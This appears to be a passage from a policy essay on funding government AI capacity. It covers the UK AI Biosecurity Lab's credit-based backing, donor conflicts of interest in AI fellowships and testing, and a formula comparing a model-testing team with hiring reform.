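The largest recent offer came as services instead of cash. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab has up to £300 million in backing, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI promised £100 million in credits for computing and for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits,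 access and technical support.

The lab therefore has £100 million that it can spend as it chooses. Credits can't pay a virologist or rent a laboratory, and they may cost the companies much less to provide than their stated value. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the announcement named no director, site or start date, and gave no period for spending the £100 million. Spread over four years, it would be £25 million a year, less than half of AISI's budget. Earlier that month, the chip company Nvidia had made a similar offer of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research.

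The credits could still be valuable. A lab that wants to search millions of genetic sequences for dangerous mutations may need a lot of computing power, and early access to the best models could save it months. But it will need enough biologists and engineers to use the credits well, so the companies' offer makes the shortage of skilled people matter more.

The lab also resembles an aid project unit in some ways. It will be an independent non-profit outside the civil service, and the government wants philanthropists to help pay for it. Its partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the government's defence laboratory and the animal health agency, all of which employ the kind of people it will need. If it hires mainly from them, Britain might gain a very good lab but weaken the agencies that would have to respond to an outbreak.

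### Who is the expert working for?

The obvious objection to all these routes is that the funder may have an interest in the advice. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and in Congress. Critics feared that Open Philanthropy was steering lawmakers towards its concern with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. The same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed about half a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices with money from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

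Supporters of fellowships reply that the donor doesn't assign the fellows to offices or supervise their work. The offices choose whom to accept and can ignore a fellow's advice. Supporters add that an office without a fellow is still exposed to outside influence, since it may have to ask a company's lobbyist how the technology works.

This is a good answer to the fear that donors will tell fellows what to write. It is less convincing about selection, because donors don't need to give instructions if the programme mostly attracts people who already agree with them. Using several unconnected funders, publishing funding sources and keeping fellows away from decisions that affect their funders would reduce the problem, but would also make the programme slower and more expensive to run.

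Passing a donor's money through a foundation does not remove the conflict of interest. Beer and spirits companies pledged $67.7 million, through a foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health, for a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking was good for health. The institutes closed the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that officials had courted the industry for money and that this cast doubt on the study's credibility. A NIST foundation that used AI companies' money to test their models would invite the same suspicion, even if the tests were flawless.

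One remedy would be to take only philanthropic money for testing, but much of the philanthropic money for AI comes from the same companies. The OpenAI Foundation holds about $180 billion in OpenAI shares, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A donor whose fortune falls when a model fails a safety test has a financial interest in the result, even if their concern about safety is sincere.

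The risk depends on what the money is for. The British lab will mainly use the companies' models to defend against disease, so its researchers won't usually be judging their suppliers. But the lab will also advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, and some of its corporate partners have a commercial interest in AI drug discovery. The lab could keep this advisory work separate from the donated credits and pay for it with public money.

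### More donations than places to put them

Private money for AI policy looks likely to grow quickly as employees of AI companies become able to sell their shares. In the 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht compares the coming donations to the Nile's floods, which could water the fields or drown them. Washington has only a handful of established AI safety advocacy groups. Donors who want to influence AI policy could overload those groups or hold back altogether, and Leicht thinks both would waste the opportunity.

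Leicht argues that whether an organisation can use money well depends on its reputation and its ability to get things done. A new group needs time in Washington, senior staff whom people there already trust, and practice in working out which arguments persuade politicians. It can't acquire these quickly once a large donation arrives. The essay therefore advises donors to say early what they want to support, so that somebody can build the organisation before the money comes.

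Large donations can also provoke opposition. Alex Bores, a candidate known for his work on AI safety, lost a 2026 Democratic primary in New York despite about $19 million of spending in his support, and a rival group spent heavily against him. Leicht reports that such fights have made some candidates avoid the subject of AI. Political spending attracts more hostility than a fellowship does, but a government AI team that depended on one well-known donor would still be easy for its opponents to attack.

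Donors' money can also work against the bodies they want to strengthen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed the letter asking Congress for more money for the American testing centre. It later ran advertisements against Lori Trahan over the draft law that would have strengthened and funded the centre, because the draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. ARI may have been right that strengthening the centre didn't justify overriding those laws. But a donor who gave to ARI to build government's technical capacity would have paid for both the letter and the campaign against the draft.

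Funders can respond to the shortage of places to put money by paying to train more people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, describes an 11-person team there that gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per person. Its grants pay for training programmes, university groups and events. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60 per cent named something the team was funding as one of the four main influences on their careers.

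The survey probably overstates the effect, since some respondents came through the organisations that the team funds, and they knew who was asking. But such programmes might expand the number of people whom AI institutes could hire, which a bigger salary budget alone would not do. In the short run, they might also compete with the institutes for staff. The essay argues that many recent recruits at AI safety organisations, including AISI, would do more good by starting or joining groups that recruit others. If AISI's recruits took this advice, it would lose staff now but might have more people to hire from later.

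### What $10 million would buy

A donor with $10 million a year could pay for about 28 experts to test new models all year, at $350,000 each, the full cost that IFP used for the American testing centre. Spread among the federal government's roughly two million civilian employees, the same sum would come to about $5 each, which would buy very little.

This comparison is unfair to general reform, because no sensible reformer would divide the money equally. A rule costs little to write and can affect every department that follows it. In 2019, for example, the US Digital Service, a small technology team in the White House, helped OPM try having experts in the field assess applicants for specialist jobs. Agencies had often relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated themselves. Congress promoted this kind of expert assessment across the government in the Chance to Compete Act, which became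 law in December 2024.

The example also shows why donors who fund cheap reforms have to allow for the chance that nothing will change. The law came five years after the first trials, and agencies still have to find experts with time to assess applicants. Private donors can pay for research, trials and drafting, but they can't change a federal rule themselves, and American private foundations generally may not pay for lobbying on specific bills.

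A simple formula puts the specialist team and the rule change on the same scale:

value = improvement × transfer × reach × chance of survival

*Improvement* is how much better the spending makes the functions it affects at their normal work. The other terms express the tests of transfer, reach and durability as percentages. For example, a 50 per cent chance of survival means the improvement is as likely as not to last until the emergency. If every function matters equally, the result is the expected improvement in the government's overall response.

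The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Each column represents $10 million a year.

| | 28-person AI team | Reform of technical hiring | $5 for each employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Transfer | 80% | Unknown | 100% |
| Reach | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of survival | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Value | 2% | 4% × transfer | 0.008% |

The AI team is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. The hiring reform is worth 4 per cent multiplied by its transfer, so it is the better investment only if transfer exceeds 50 per cent. Spreading the money equally does worse by a factor of 250, even with perfect transfer.

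The 10 per cent improvement from the reform already includes the chance of failure. For example, a 40 per cent improvement in technical hiring with a one in four chance of happening counts as 10 per cent. If that chance fell to one in eight, the reform would need 100 per cent transfer to equal the team. If instead the team's chance of survival fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the reform would need only 25 per cent transfer.

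These small changes in the guesses change the result a lot, so a donor can't use the formula to determine which option is better. A donor can use it to find which guess affects the decision most, and then check whether there is any evidence for that guess. For example, the purchasing studies provide some evidence for the improvement figure but none for the transfer figure.

The formula also leaves out how the team and the reform affect each other. A government has to notice a danger and then act on it. If it has an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time and a 30 per cent chance of acting well if it does, its chance of success is 24 per cent. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points brings the total to 27 per cent, but raising the second by ten points brings it to 32 per cent. If the starting figures were reversed, improving the chance of noticing would help more. A donor with $10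 million could therefore be right to fund administrative reform in a country with a large testing team and slow departments, but a testing team in a well-run country where nobody can test a model.
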